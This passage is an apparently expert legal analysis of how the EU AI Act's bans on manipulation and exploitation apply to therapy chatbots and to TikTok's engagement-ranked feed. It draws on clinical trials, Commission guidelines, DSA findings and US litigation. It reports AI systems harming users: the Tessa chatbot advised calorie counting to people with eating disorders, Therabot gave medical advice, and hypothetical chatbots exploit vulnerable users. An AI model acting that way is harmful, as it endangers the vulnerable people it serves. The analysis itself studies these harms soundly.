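EU law treats the same software differently depending on what its maker claims it does. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) explains that a chatbot probably falls under the Medical Devices Regulation if its maker markets it as addressing specific mental health conditions or guiding users through therapeutic interventions. Software intended to treat or alleviate a disease is a medical device, and its maker has to meet strict safety requirements. The maker of an app marketed only for relaxation or better habits usually doesn't have to meet them, even if many of the app's users are depressed.

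| | Sold to treat depression | Sold for general well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Medical Devices Regulation | Probably applies | Usually does not apply |
| "High-risk" duties under the AI Act | Possible, because the Act covers certain products regulated by EU safety law | Unusual, unless the app recognises emotions from biometric data such as the voice |
| Manipulation and exploitation bans | Apply | Apply |

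Some products sit close to the boundary between emotional support and medical treatment. *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (2025), the ISRCTN registry entry for an Israeli trial, calls the chatbot Kai an "emotional support companion" but lists anxiety, depression and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) among the things the researchers want it to improve. A company that quoted such a trial to sell its app as a treatment for anxiety would be making a medical claim, although the research plan itself is not an advertisement.

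A maker thus has a reason to keep medical claims out of its marketing. Leaving them out does not help it under Article 5, however, and the European Commission thinks the most harmful self-help chatbots may already fall under the two bans.

### What the trials found

The 2025 trial of Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College in the US, was the first randomised trial of a generative AI chatbot for treating mental illness. Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues recruited 210 adults who had major depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder (*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*). Some got Therabot, with daily prompts to use it for four weeks and optional access for four more. The rest went on a waiting list. Therabot's users improved more than people on the waiting list in all three groups, at four and eight weeks. Their symptoms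 fell by an average of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for eating concerns, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). Those percentages overstate the chatbot's effect, since some people get better while they wait.

In the larger Kai trial, *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 995 distressed students to twelve weeks of Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. On a 21-point anxiety scale, Kai's users improved by 2.17 points more than the therapy group and 2.15 points more than the waiting list. The group therapy evidently did next to nothing for anxiety, so the trial is poor evidence about how Kai compares with human therapy that works. Kai's users also improved more than the waiting list on depression, but PTSD symptoms did not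 differ between the groups.

Therapy chatbots lose most of their advantage when they are compared with other self-help tools. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) compared the app Limbic Care with a digital workbook containing the same CBT course. Each of the 540 US adults in the study received one or the other. Over six weeks, people opened the app 2.4 times as often as the workbook and spent 3.8 times as long with it, but their anxiety and depression fell by about the same amount. The researchers work for the company behind the app, which makes the lack of a clinical advantage more believable.

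*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared the therapy app ChatMind with ordinary ChatGPT and with no treatment, in 147 adults over three weeks. Both chatbots lowered depression on one questionnaire but not on a second, and ChatMind did no better than ChatGPT. With so few people, the trial could easily have missed a modest difference.

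Pooled results are mixed too. Yesil (2026), in *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value*, summarises an analysis of 20 randomised trials. It found a small benefit for depression, about a fifth of a standard deviation, but a stricter calculation did not rule out zero. There was no statistically significant benefit for anxiety, 14 of the trials had a high risk of bias, and few followed people for more than three months. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* pools ten trials of CBT chatbots and reports twice that benefit for depression, but again none for anxiety. Among students, *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* reports a benefit for anxiety, though only from four comparisons with groups that received little or no treatment. Yesil's *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental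 Distress* (2026) describes one of the longer studies, in which a year's access to a chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression in new and expectant mothers.

Therapy chatbots probably help some people with depression a little, at least for a few weeks. This benefit makes it easier for a provider to explain, under Article 5, why its product tries to change behaviour. But the Limbic Care trial shows that people can use an app far more without getting better any faster, so a provider cannot justify features that prolong use just by calling them therapeutic.

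The trials also make it harder to argue that attachment to a chatbot is harmful. Therabot's users reported a bond with the chatbot about as strong as patients usually report with a human therapist. In the Kai trial, students who felt a stronger bond used the chatbot more and improved more. That is a correlation, and people who are getting better may grow fond of whatever they think is helping. Still, an authority could not treat attachment to a therapy chatbot as a harm in itself. It would have to look at whether the user was recovering or only continuing to use the chatbot.

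### Failures and users in crisis

The best-known failure is Tessa, a chatbot run by the National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity. The charity withdrew it in 2023 after users reported that it had advised them to count calories and lose weight, which can make an eating disorder worse. Tessa had started as a scripted program, and its supplier had later added generative AI.

Therabot also made mistakes, but staff were monitoring it. Heinz and colleagues report that staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, for example when Therabot gave medical advice. The Kai trial had a similar arrangement. According to a press release on EurekAlert!, a human support team is available around the clock, and the system alerts it to signs of acute distress. Both trials therefore tested a chatbot backed by human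 staff, and a company that offers the chatbot without them cannot assume that it will be as safe. According to Dartmouth, the researchers warn that these systems can endanger users in a crisis if no clinician oversees them.

In the pilot study *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants triggered an automatic safety alert. The team reviewed every alert within two hours and did not need to contact anyone. At that rate, the operator of an app with 100,000 users would have to review alerts for 8,000 people.

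Limbic Care relies more on software. A separate program checks each message for signs of a crisis before the language model answers, and checks the answer before the user sees it. If it detects a crisis, it refers the user to crisis services. McFadyen and colleagues found no more adverse events with the app than with the workbook, but they had excluded anyone who said they were at risk of harming themselves, so the trial can't show how well the program works for the people who need it most. BEUC's test of a therapist character on Character.AI showed that sympathetic replies are no substitute for referrals to crisis services.

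It is unknown how often therapy chatbots harm people. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a review of 119 papers that lists 22 types of mental health harm from chatbots, but says it is unclear how often false statements, bias or flattery occur and how they affect users. An authority could use such a list to decide what to look for in a product, but it would still need evidence that the product was reasonably likely to cause one of those harms.

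### Three health examples in the Guidelines

The European Commission's Guidelines contain three examples of health chatbots that come out differently, and the reasons are more useful than the results.

In paragraph 84, the European Commission describes a well-being chatbot that was intended to support a healthy lifestyle with tailored advice on psychological and physical exercises, but that exploits users' individual vulnerabilities and gets them to exercise excessively without rest or water. The Commission says the manipulation ban applies if the provider could reasonably expect some users to follow the advice and suffer serious harm, such as a heart attack, and took no appropriate measures to prevent it, even if the provider meant well. To prevent such harm, the provider could, for instance, have tested the chatbot with simulated users who are ashamed of their weight or report chest pain,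 and made it tell them to stop exercising.

The therapy chatbot in paragraph 108 offers coping strategies to people with mental disabilities. It exploits their limited intellectual capacities to get them to buy expensive medical products, or nudges them into behaviour that harms them or others. The exploitation ban can apply even if the chatbot describes each product accurately, but the purchases must cause significant harm. In a similar example in paragraph 118, a system that detects users' emotions sells them ineffective products by promising unrealistic mental health benefits, and they lose money while their condition gets worse.

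The chatbot in paragraph 134 uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking, and it falls outside the bans. Article 5(1)(a) covers subliminal techniques, so whether the chatbot is banned depends entirely on harm. The European Commission reasons that the discomfort of quitting is temporary and unavoidable, that the health benefit outweighs it, and that the chatbot makes no hidden attempt to influence users beyond promoting healthy habits.

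The second of those reasons calls for caution. The test in Article 5 is whether significant harm is reasonably likely, and the article does not provide for weighing serious harm against a larger benefit. The example does not need that comparison, because withdrawal symptoms are normally too mild and brief to count as significant harm. If a provider's method left one user in a hundred suicidal, the provider could not defend it on the grounds that the other ninety-nine had quit smoking. Few providers could prove a large benefit in any case, because the trial evidence for most therapy chatbots is weak.

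The third reason is that the technique serves the user's interests. If the provider used the same hidden cues to sell the user a 4,000-euro "detox" stay, the technique would serve the provider at the user's expense, and the ban could apply if buyers suffered serious financial harm. The therapy chatbot in paragraph 108 has that conflict of interest from the start. The fitness coach has no such conflict, because its provider gains nothing when a customer has a heart attack. It still breaches the ban because the harm was foreseeable and the provider did too little to prevent it. A conflict of interest is therefore strong evidence of a breach, but an authority can prove a breach without it.

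### Why bad advice alone is not manipulation

The coach in paragraph 84's example exploits individual vulnerabilities, so the paragraph doesn't ban every health chatbot that gives dangerous advice. A coach that wrongly tells every user that drinking water during exercise is unnecessary makes a dangerous error, but it is only giving false information. A coach that detects that a user is ashamed of her body, and tells her after each session that only lazy people rest, may cause her the same harm, but it does so through a manipulative technique, because it uses her shame to override her judgement.

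The distinction keeps the ban from covering every unreliable chatbot. SmarterArticles describes a test, published in February 2026, in which 16 physicians assessed 888 answers from four general assistants to questions like those patients ask. They rated 5% of Claude's answers and 13.5% of GPT-4o's as unsafe. If each unsafe answer were a banned technique, none of the four assistants could have stayed on the EU market.

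Therapy chatbots get less leeway for false statements than other products. The Guidelines' exemption for hallucinations is meant mainly for fields less sensitive than health, so a provider that sells a chatbot as mental health support can't easily rely on it. An authority would still have to prove deception. That would be easier if the chatbot regularly gave false assurances, for example that users can safely stop their medication, than if it gave a single wrong answer.

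Tessa shows how a harmful product can fall outside both bans. Advice to count calories is ordinary diet advice, and nothing suggests that Tessa used its users' fears to make them follow it. An authority could argue that the exploitation ban applies because the charity offered Tessa to people with eating disorders, for whom such advice is predictably dangerous. But Tessa seems to have failed to account for their vulnerability rather than exploited it. The argument would have been much stronger if the charity had known about the advice and left the chatbot running.

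### The exception for medical treatment

Recital 29 allows for lawful medical treatment. In paragraph 132, the European Commission explains that AI may use subliminal techniques to treat a mental illness or in physical rehabilitation, provided the treatment follows the applicable law and medical standards. These requirements include explicit consent from the patient or a legal representative.

The stop-smoking chatbot does not need this exception because it is unlikely to cause significant harm. The exception matters for treatments that are hard on the patient. A trauma program, for example, might cause weeks of severe distress before it brings relief, and a clinic could lawfully use it with patients who agreed to it knowing what it involved.

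The maker of a well-being app will struggle to use the exception for medical treatment. If the app's terms state that it does not provide medical treatment, the maker can hardly tell an authority that a hidden technique was part of one. If the maker then calls the app a treatment after all, the authority may ask why it does not comply with the Medical Devices Regulation. A box that users tick at registration is also unlikely to be enough, because users cannot explicitly agree to a technique they do not know about.

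### When a mental illness counts as a disability

The exploitation ban covers people with disabilities but does not mention people who are ill. The Act takes its definition of disability from Directive (EU) 2019/882, the EU's accessibility law. Under that definition, a long-term impairment counts as a disability if, combined with barriers in society, it may hinder someone from participating fully and on equal terms with others.

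A mental illness can meet this definition. In *HK Danmark* (2013), a case about discrimination at work, the Court of Justice held that a limitation caused by an illness can be a disability if it is long-term, whether or not the illness is curable. Schizophrenia or recurrent depression that has kept someone out of work for years would qualify, but a few bad weeks after a separation would not. The European Commission leaves many cases between these unsettled, because its Guidelines set no minimum duration and don't address whether a person needs a diagnosis.

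Makers of therapy chatbots can't tell from their own data whether users are disabled in the legal sense. The questionnaires in the trials ask about the past two weeks, so a high score shows that a person is unwell now but gives little evidence of how long this will last or whether it keeps them from working or seeing friends. Many users are probably ill without being legally disabled. For them, as for lonely users of companion apps, only the manipulation ban can apply.

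Where a user does have a disability, the ban applies only if the product also exploits a weakness that comes from it. The example in paragraph 108 refers to limited intellectual capacities, which only some disabilities involve. Most people with depression understand what a product costs. Their weakness may be hopelessness, which makes a promised cure hard to resist. A person with bipolar disorder may spend recklessly during a manic episode but carefully at other times. If a chatbot learned to recognise such episodes from the person's writing and offered its most expensive programme then, it would be exploiting the disability.

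## TikTok's For You feed

TikTok is a short-video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Its main screen, the For You feed, shows one full-screen video at a time, chosen by a recommender system. The feed doesn't talk to users or pretend to be a friend, so an authority cannot base a case against it on flattery or pleas to stay. The authority would have to show that choosing and ordering other people's videos can itself manipulate adults or exploit children. Much of the public evidence comes from preliminary findings that the European Commission issued against TikTok in 2026 under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a separate law that regulates online platforms.

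### How the feed chooses the next video

TikTok has too many videos to score every one for every user. Feeds of this kind therefore start by picking a smaller set of candidates, such as videos that people with similar habits watched to the end. A model then predicts what the user would do with each candidate, for example how likely they are to like it and how long they would watch. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results and shows the video with the highest total.

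The New York Times article *How TikTok Reads Your Mind* (Smith, 2021) described a simplified version of the feed's ranking formula, taken from an internal TikTok document. The formula added up the predicted likes, comments, plays and playing time, each multiplied by its own weight. According to the document, TikTok wanted people to come back and to spend more time in the app. The company may well have changed the details since then.

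Suppose the system has two candidates for a 16-year-old user, a cooking lesson and a weight-loss diary. All the numbers are invented.

| Prediction | Weight | Cooking lesson | Weight-loss diary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 20 points | 30%, so 6.0 | 10%, so 2.0 |
| Chance of a comment | 40 points | 5%, so 2.0 | 4%, so 1.6 |
| Expected watch time | 0.5 points per second | 12 seconds, so 6.0 | 30 seconds, so 15.0 |
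| Total | | 14.0 | 18.6 |

The diary comes first because she would probably watch it for longer, although she is three times as likely to like the cooking lesson. If the company cut the weight on watch time to 0.1 points per second, the cooking lesson would score 9.2 and the diary 6.6. The order would reverse even though the predictions about her stayed the same.

With the original weights, the system shows her the diary, and she watches for 40 seconds instead of the predicted 30. The system then raises its predictions for similar videos, so they score higher next time. Watch time alone does not show whether she enjoyed the video, disliked it or worried about her own weight.

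Suppose she taps "not interested", and the system takes 5 points off every weight-loss video. The diary would then score 13.6, just below the cooking lesson. But if she pauses on another weight-loss video and the expected watch time rises from 30 to 32 seconds, the diary's score rises to 14.6 and weight-loss videos are back on top. A control can therefore work at first and then fail because watch time counts for more in the score.

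### Infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications

Three other features keep people watching, and none of them requires AI. Infinite scroll loads more videos as the user nears the end of the list, so there is never a natural place to stop. Autoplay starts a video without a tap. Notifications bring people back after they have closed the app. A company can send them at a fixed time, such as six every evening, or use a model to predict when each person is most likely to respond.

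Article 5 covers only AI systems, so it matters which of the feed's features use AI. A feed that showed the newest videos first, with infinite scroll and autoplay, might keep a teenager awake just as late without any AI. When these features deliver videos chosen by a model, an authority can argue that they are part of the AI system's effect on the user. TikTok could reply that infinite scroll and autoplay follow fixed rules and are not AI techniques. The authority's argument is stronger for a notification timed by a model than for infinite scroll.

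### What the DSA requires of TikTok

Under Article 34 of the DSA, platforms with more than 45 million EU users must assess the systemic risks of their services, including risks to minors and to people's physical and mental well-being. They must also examine how their recommender systems influence those risks. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks.

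Article 25 of the Digital Services Act also forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate people, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions, unless consumer or data protection law already covers the practice. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations, and Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer a version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling. Under Article 28, platforms that minors can use must give them a high level of privacy, safety and security.

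*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines the risk assessment that TikTok published for 2025. TikTok accepts in the assessment that recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing of some material, which it calls "Concentrated Content", can harm well-being even if every video follows TikTok's rules. But TikTok rates all "Online Engagement Risks" together, as medium-high before safeguards and medium after them, so readers can't tell how likely or severe it thinks the harm from repeated recommendations is.

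TikTok's main safeguard is "dispersion", which breaks up series of similar videos. Isola notes that TikTok does not disclose how much repetition it allows. To support the lower rating, TikTok cites removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. These figures do not show whether dispersion works, because dispersion applies to videos that TikTok does not remove.

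### The Commission's findings of 2026

The European Commission opened its investigation on 19 February 2024, as IT-Online reported. It has since issued three preliminary findings on design and the protection of minors.

| Date in 2026 | Main criticism | Changes the Commission wants |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | Addictive features harm well-being, and TikTok neither assessed nor reduced the risk properly | Disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt the recommender system |
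| 24 July | Minors can make their accounts public, and TikTok can recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to anyone | Show minors' videos by default only to people they have accepted, keep them inaccessible outside TikTok, and leave them out of the For You feed |
| 6 November | The feed leads users into "rabbit holes" of similar videos, and the safeguards do not work | Give more weight to stated preferences, stop using viewing time, make controls easier to use and test the algorithm regularly |

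The February finding covers infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the personalised recommender system. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), constantly showing users new content can put them into "autopilot mode", which research links to compulsive behaviour and weaker self-control. The Commission also found that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it. It considers TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss and its parental controls too demanding for many parents.

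For that finding, the Commission reviewed internal data, TikTok's answers to its questions and the scientific literature, and interviewed experts on behavioural addiction. It has not published a measurement of how much each feature adds to compulsive use. The finding is therefore hard to use under Article 5, because much of the effect could come from parts of the app that don't use AI.

The July finding has less to do with ranking. The European Commission's *Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026) concerns who can see videos made by minors, rather than how the feed affects minors who watch it.

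The November finding deals directly with the recommender system. The European Commission's concern in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* is the endless repetition of videos about sadness, isolation or body image, especially for minors and vulnerable adults. According to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, psychologists, psychiatrists and system design specialists helped investigators examine some 20,000 videos. The investigators chose videos that were legal and followed TikTok's rules, including trends such as "what I eat in a day". They also obtained internal documents and data, and kept their testing methods secret so that platforms could not prepare for them.

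Officials told Martin that dispersion was ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. The reason is the same as in the invented example above. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the Commission as saying that the algorithm puts viewing time ahead of a user's choice to see less of something.

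In February a TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In November the company called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gave users direct control over what they see (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*).

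None of the three findings is final. TikTok can inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult the European Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026) reports that a fine could come in 2027.

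The Commission has dealt separately with other parts of TikTok's business, including TikTok Lite's reward programme and advertising transparency, which matters for tracing scams. It also opened proceedings over Facebook and Instagram in May 2024, citing possible addictive behaviour and rabbit holes. Officials told Martin that they were looking beyond TikTok and that the case had inspired a provision of the proposed KIDS Act, which would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children.

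### Test accounts and a control group

The human rights organisation Amnesty International has also tested the feed. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) reports that in some cases a child's account went from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some about suicidal thoughts, in under an hour. TikTok disputes such findings and points to its rules and user tools.

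Tests with research accounts show what the feed can recommend when a user keeps engaging with one subject. Real teenagers watch videos on a range of subjects and spend time off the app, so these tests cannot show how many of them end up with a similar feed or whether the videos made them ill.

TikTok itself may hold more informative evidence. Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old American, took his own life in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos related to sadness and suicide. According to Martin's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, an internal TikTok review found that he was in a control group of about 10% of users, from whom TikTok had withheld design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects.

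If TikTok assigned people to that group at random, as companies normally do in such tests, researchers could use its records to measure what the changes achieved. They could compare how many distressing videos people in each group saw, how late they stayed up and how often they searched for ways to hurt themselves. If the groups did not differ, TikTok would have a useful defence. A clear difference would link at least some of the harm to how the feed selected videos, although a comparison across all users couldn't prove what caused one boy's death.

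### American trials and settlements

In the United States, juries have considered similar claims against other platforms. On 24 March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to pay 375 million dollars for breaking the state's consumer protection law. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in designing their platforms and awarded one young woman almost 6 million dollars. TikTok had settled with her before the trial. The dates and sums come from QOSHE's *Two verdicts in two days* (2026).

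In June, a judge refused to overturn the Los Angeles verdict, which held the companies liable for harming the woman's health through addictive design, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). The New Mexico judge later ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026). Meta disagrees with the New Mexico verdict.

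Companies have settled several other cases during or shortly before trial, and many more are pending. In August, during the second week of a federal trial in Oakland, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle with 48 states. The states had accused it of using infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications to exploit adolescents' developmental vulnerabilities, Fortune (2026) reports. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing, according to Tech Policy Press.

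TikTok settled with Alabama in September, just before trial, for at least 100 million dollars. ABC News' *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million* (2026) reports that the changes for teenagers in the state include a two-hour daily limit, no use between midnight and 6 a.m. and the option of a feed without personalisation. A second Los Angeles trial ended in early November during jury selection, when Snap settled with the two plaintiffs, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*. Meta had already settled with both. In May, the campaign group Tech Oversight Project (2026) expected the next federal trial brought by a school district to take place in January 2027.

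The Los Angeles verdict is the most relevant to Article 5, because the jury connected a platform's design to harm suffered by a particular person. But the jury applied American negligence law to other companies' products, and negligent design need not involve a manipulative technique. The settlements establish even less about causation, but they make it hard for any large platform to claim it could not have foreseen such harm.

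### Watching more without wanting more

The November finding rests on the assumption that people can watch a lot of something they would rather see less of. Several experiments on other platforms at least partly support this assumption.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 users of Twitter, now X. It compared the posts that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm chose for each user with the newest posts from the accounts they followed. The algorithm chose more political posts that expressed anger or attacked the other side, and users did not prefer the political posts it chose. Across all topics, though, they slightly preferred the algorithm's choices.

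The study also found that ranking the same posts by what users said they wanted would reduce anger and hostility in the feed, but might increase the number of posts that supported the user's existing views. Users may also find it tiring to keep stating their preferences, which is one reason companies like to use viewing behaviour instead.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) describe an experiment they ran with Meta around the 2020 US election. For three months, they gave randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a feed that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but saw more political and untrustworthy content. Their political attitudes did not measurably change.

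A duller feed would also reduce time in the app, so a reduction does not prove that the usual feed had overridden anyone's judgement. *Digital Addiction* (2022), by the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, offers more direct evidence. In a randomised experiment with American smartphone users, people who could set limits on their own future use cut it substantially. People who were temporarily paid to use social media less also used it less after the payments stopped. *Digital Addiction* estimates that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. This figure depends on an economic model and covers several apps, so it cannot separate the effect of the ranking from that of infinite scroll, friends' messages or habit.

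### Do feeds harm adolescents' mental health?

Researchers disagree about whether social media explains the decline in adolescent mental health in several countries. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that smartphones and social media are a major cause. He points to the timing of the decline, the links between heavy use and depression, and experiments in which people reduced their use. Reviewing the book in *Nature*, the psychologist Candice Odgers replied that most of the evidence is correlational, and that young people who already have mental health problems may use social media more or differently.

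Large surveys usually find weak links between technology use and adolescents' well-being. *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) analysed data on more than 350,000 adolescents and found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the differences in their well-being. The US National Academies' literature review, *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2024), did not find enough support for the claim that social media changes adolescents' health across the population.

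Trials in which people leave a platform provide better evidence on causation, though mostly for adults. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) paid people to stay off Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 US election. Compared with people who stayed off for only one week, their emotional state improved very slightly, by 0.06 standard deviations without Facebook and 0.04 without Instagram. The benefit of leaving Instagram appeared mainly among women under 25.

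Average effects are less decisive under Article 5 than this debate suggests. A feed could be harmless for most 15-year-olds and still predictably worsen an eating disorder in a few, and authorities may assess such individual cases. But someone has to identify those few and show how the feed affected them. Surveys of how many hours people spend on their phones can't do this, because an hour of cooking videos counts the same as an hour of weight-loss diaries.

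### Engagement ranking under the manipulation ban

The recommender system behind the feed is an AI system, since it infers from a person's behaviour which video to show. TikTok develops and runs the system, so the company is both its provider and its deployer.

It is harder to say whether the ranking is a **manipulative technique**. TikTok can rely on paragraph 128 of the Guidelines, which treats personalised recommendations as lawful persuasion if the method is transparent and users can set preferences and controls. People know that the feed reacts to what they watch. They can tap "not interested" or refresh the feed, and since 2023 TikTok has let EU users switch off personalisation.

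This defence depends on whether the controls work. If the Commission is right that viewing time overrides a user's request to see less of something, the feed does not fit the example. Switching off personalisation is a poor substitute for someone who wants to stop seeing diet videos but keep seeing football. Optional tools may also reach few people. The KGI, a research institute at Georgetown University, cites internal Meta data in which fewer than 2% of young users adopted some safety tools. Low uptake alone proves little, because some users may be content with the default.

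A feed can fail the test for lawful persuasion without being manipulative. Ranking by predicted interest is a common commercial practice, and if it were a banned technique, the ban would also cover online shops, music apps and news sites. The authority would need something more, such as a system that keeps showing distressing videos to someone who has asked for fewer of them, because distress makes that person watch for longer. It would not have to show that anyone planned this. TikTok would also find it difficult to call the effect incidental, given its own risk assessment, although its dispersion measures count in its favour if it can show that they work.

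The authority could also argue that the feed is subliminal. The Guidelines list techniques that alter a person's sense of time as subliminal, and many people lose track of time while scrolling through a feed. But a good novel has the same effect. Unless the authority can show that the ranking itself disrupts people's sense of time, infinite scroll is a better explanation, and it may involve no AI.

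Under the manipulation ban, the technique must also lead people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The European Commission's 2021 guidance on the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive counts continuing to use a service, for example by scrolling through a feed, as a transactional decision. The AI Act Guidelines borrow their test of distortion from that directive, so it makes sense to count scrolling as a decision here too, even though a single swipe hardly feels like one. Otherwise, the designs that most effectively put people on "autopilot" would be the safest legally, because their users might seem to make no decisions at all.

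Other decisions may be easier to prove. For example, a teenager who sees several hundred weight-loss videos may decide to stop eating lunch. An authority relying on that decision would have to separate the effect of TikTok's ranking from the effect of the videos, which other people made. It could compare users who saw the same videos occasionally with users who saw them in long runs.

Either way, the authority must show that the technique appreciably impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision. *Digital Addiction* offers some support, since its participants did not fully foresee their own self-control problems. But most adults who stay up scrolling know they will be tired the next day. The manipulation ban probably does not apply when an ordinary adult watches too many funny videos. The case is stronger when the feed keeps showing an adult videos about self-harm after the person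 has repeatedly tried to stop seeing them.

### Children and the exploitation ban

As with companion chatbots, the exploitation ban is easier to apply to users under 18. Its text does not mention a decision, so an authority could rely on the behaviour itself, such as a 13-year-old watching until two in the morning on most school nights.

TikTok also knows more about its young users than a company that never asks their age. Its risk assessment has a separate category for users who declare an age of 13 to 17. Isola reports that TikTok identifies extended use, Concentrated Content and comparison with others as possible threats to these users' mental well-being. A company that knows its feed harms children and leaves it unchanged could be exploiting their age, by analogy with the Guidelines' rule on known discrimination.

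TikTok would argue, as Character Technologies could, that it treats everyone alike, so only the manipulation ban should apply. This objection is serious if the case rests on the ranking formula alone, but weaker if TikTok's data show that the formula has a particular effect on children, such as leaving them less able than adults to stop watching at night. Personalisation could also exploit age more directly, if the system detected that a child lingers on videos about bodies and used this to hold their attention.

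Under the distinction in paragraph 116, showing a child more videos about volcanoes is a legitimate way to keep the child engaged. Showing a child more weight-loss videos after midnight, because tired children watch them longest, would be exploitative. The February finding concerns data on how long minors use TikTok at night and how often they open it, which would help to show where TikTok falls between these two cases.

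### Can anyone trace harm to the ranking?

Compulsive use could cause the kind of combined harm that paragraph 90 of the Guidelines covers, and an eating disorder or self-harm would count as significant harm by itself. It would be harder to show that the ranking made the harm reasonably likely, because the cause could instead be the videos themselves, the lack of a stopping point, bullying at school or an illness that began earlier.

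An experiment that changes only the ranking can separate these causes. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) did this without a platform's help, using a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 people over ten days. Feelings towards the opposing party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale. The platform's interface and the supply of posts stayed the same, so the order caused the difference.

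Nobody has published a comparable trial of sad or weight-loss videos among teenagers on TikTok. A trial that showed them more of these videos would be hard to justify, but researchers could randomly assign some teenagers to see fewer and measure their sleep, mood and eating. TikTok could run the same test on a larger scale by reducing the weight its algorithm gives to viewing time for a random group. If it has already done so, the results should be among the first documents an authority requests.

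The precautionary approach in paragraph 115 helps an authority that has good but incomplete evidence about children, though the authority still needs a plausible causal link. Based on public evidence, an authority could reasonably suspect that the feed harms some vulnerable minors, but it would probably need TikTok's internal data to prove a breach of Article 5.

### Why a DSA breach would not prove a breach of Article 5

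If the European Commission confirms its November finding, it would be deciding that TikTok failed to assess and reduce a risk properly. That would not be a finding that TikTok manipulated or exploited anyone.

| What an authority has to show | DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) and (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Inadequate assessment of systemic risks, or inadequate measures against them | A banned technique, or exploitation of a protected vulnerability |
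| Effect on behaviour | No separate condition | Material distortion |
| Harm | Actual or foreseeable negative effects on well-being | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely, linked to the distortion |
| Features without AI | Covered | Covered only as part of an AI system, if at all |

A platform could break the DSA by carelessly assessing the risks of a fairly safe feed. Even a finding under Article 25 of the DSA, whose wording is much closer to the manipulation ban, would not be enough to prove a breach of the ban, because Article 25 does not require significant harm. Under paragraph 139 of the Guidelines, dark patterns must also meet this condition to fall under the ban, and the authority would still have to prove the ban's other conditions.

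A confirmed finding would still help in an Article 5 case. It could establish that the controls do not work, which would undermine the defence of lawful persuasion. It could also establish that TikTok knew of the risk. If TikTok kept the same ranking after such a decision, it could no longer call the effect on its users incidental. If it stopped using viewing time to rank videos and minors then used the app much less at night, the drop would provide some of the missing evidence about cause and effect.

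## Games, learning apps and toys that use AI to personalise rewards

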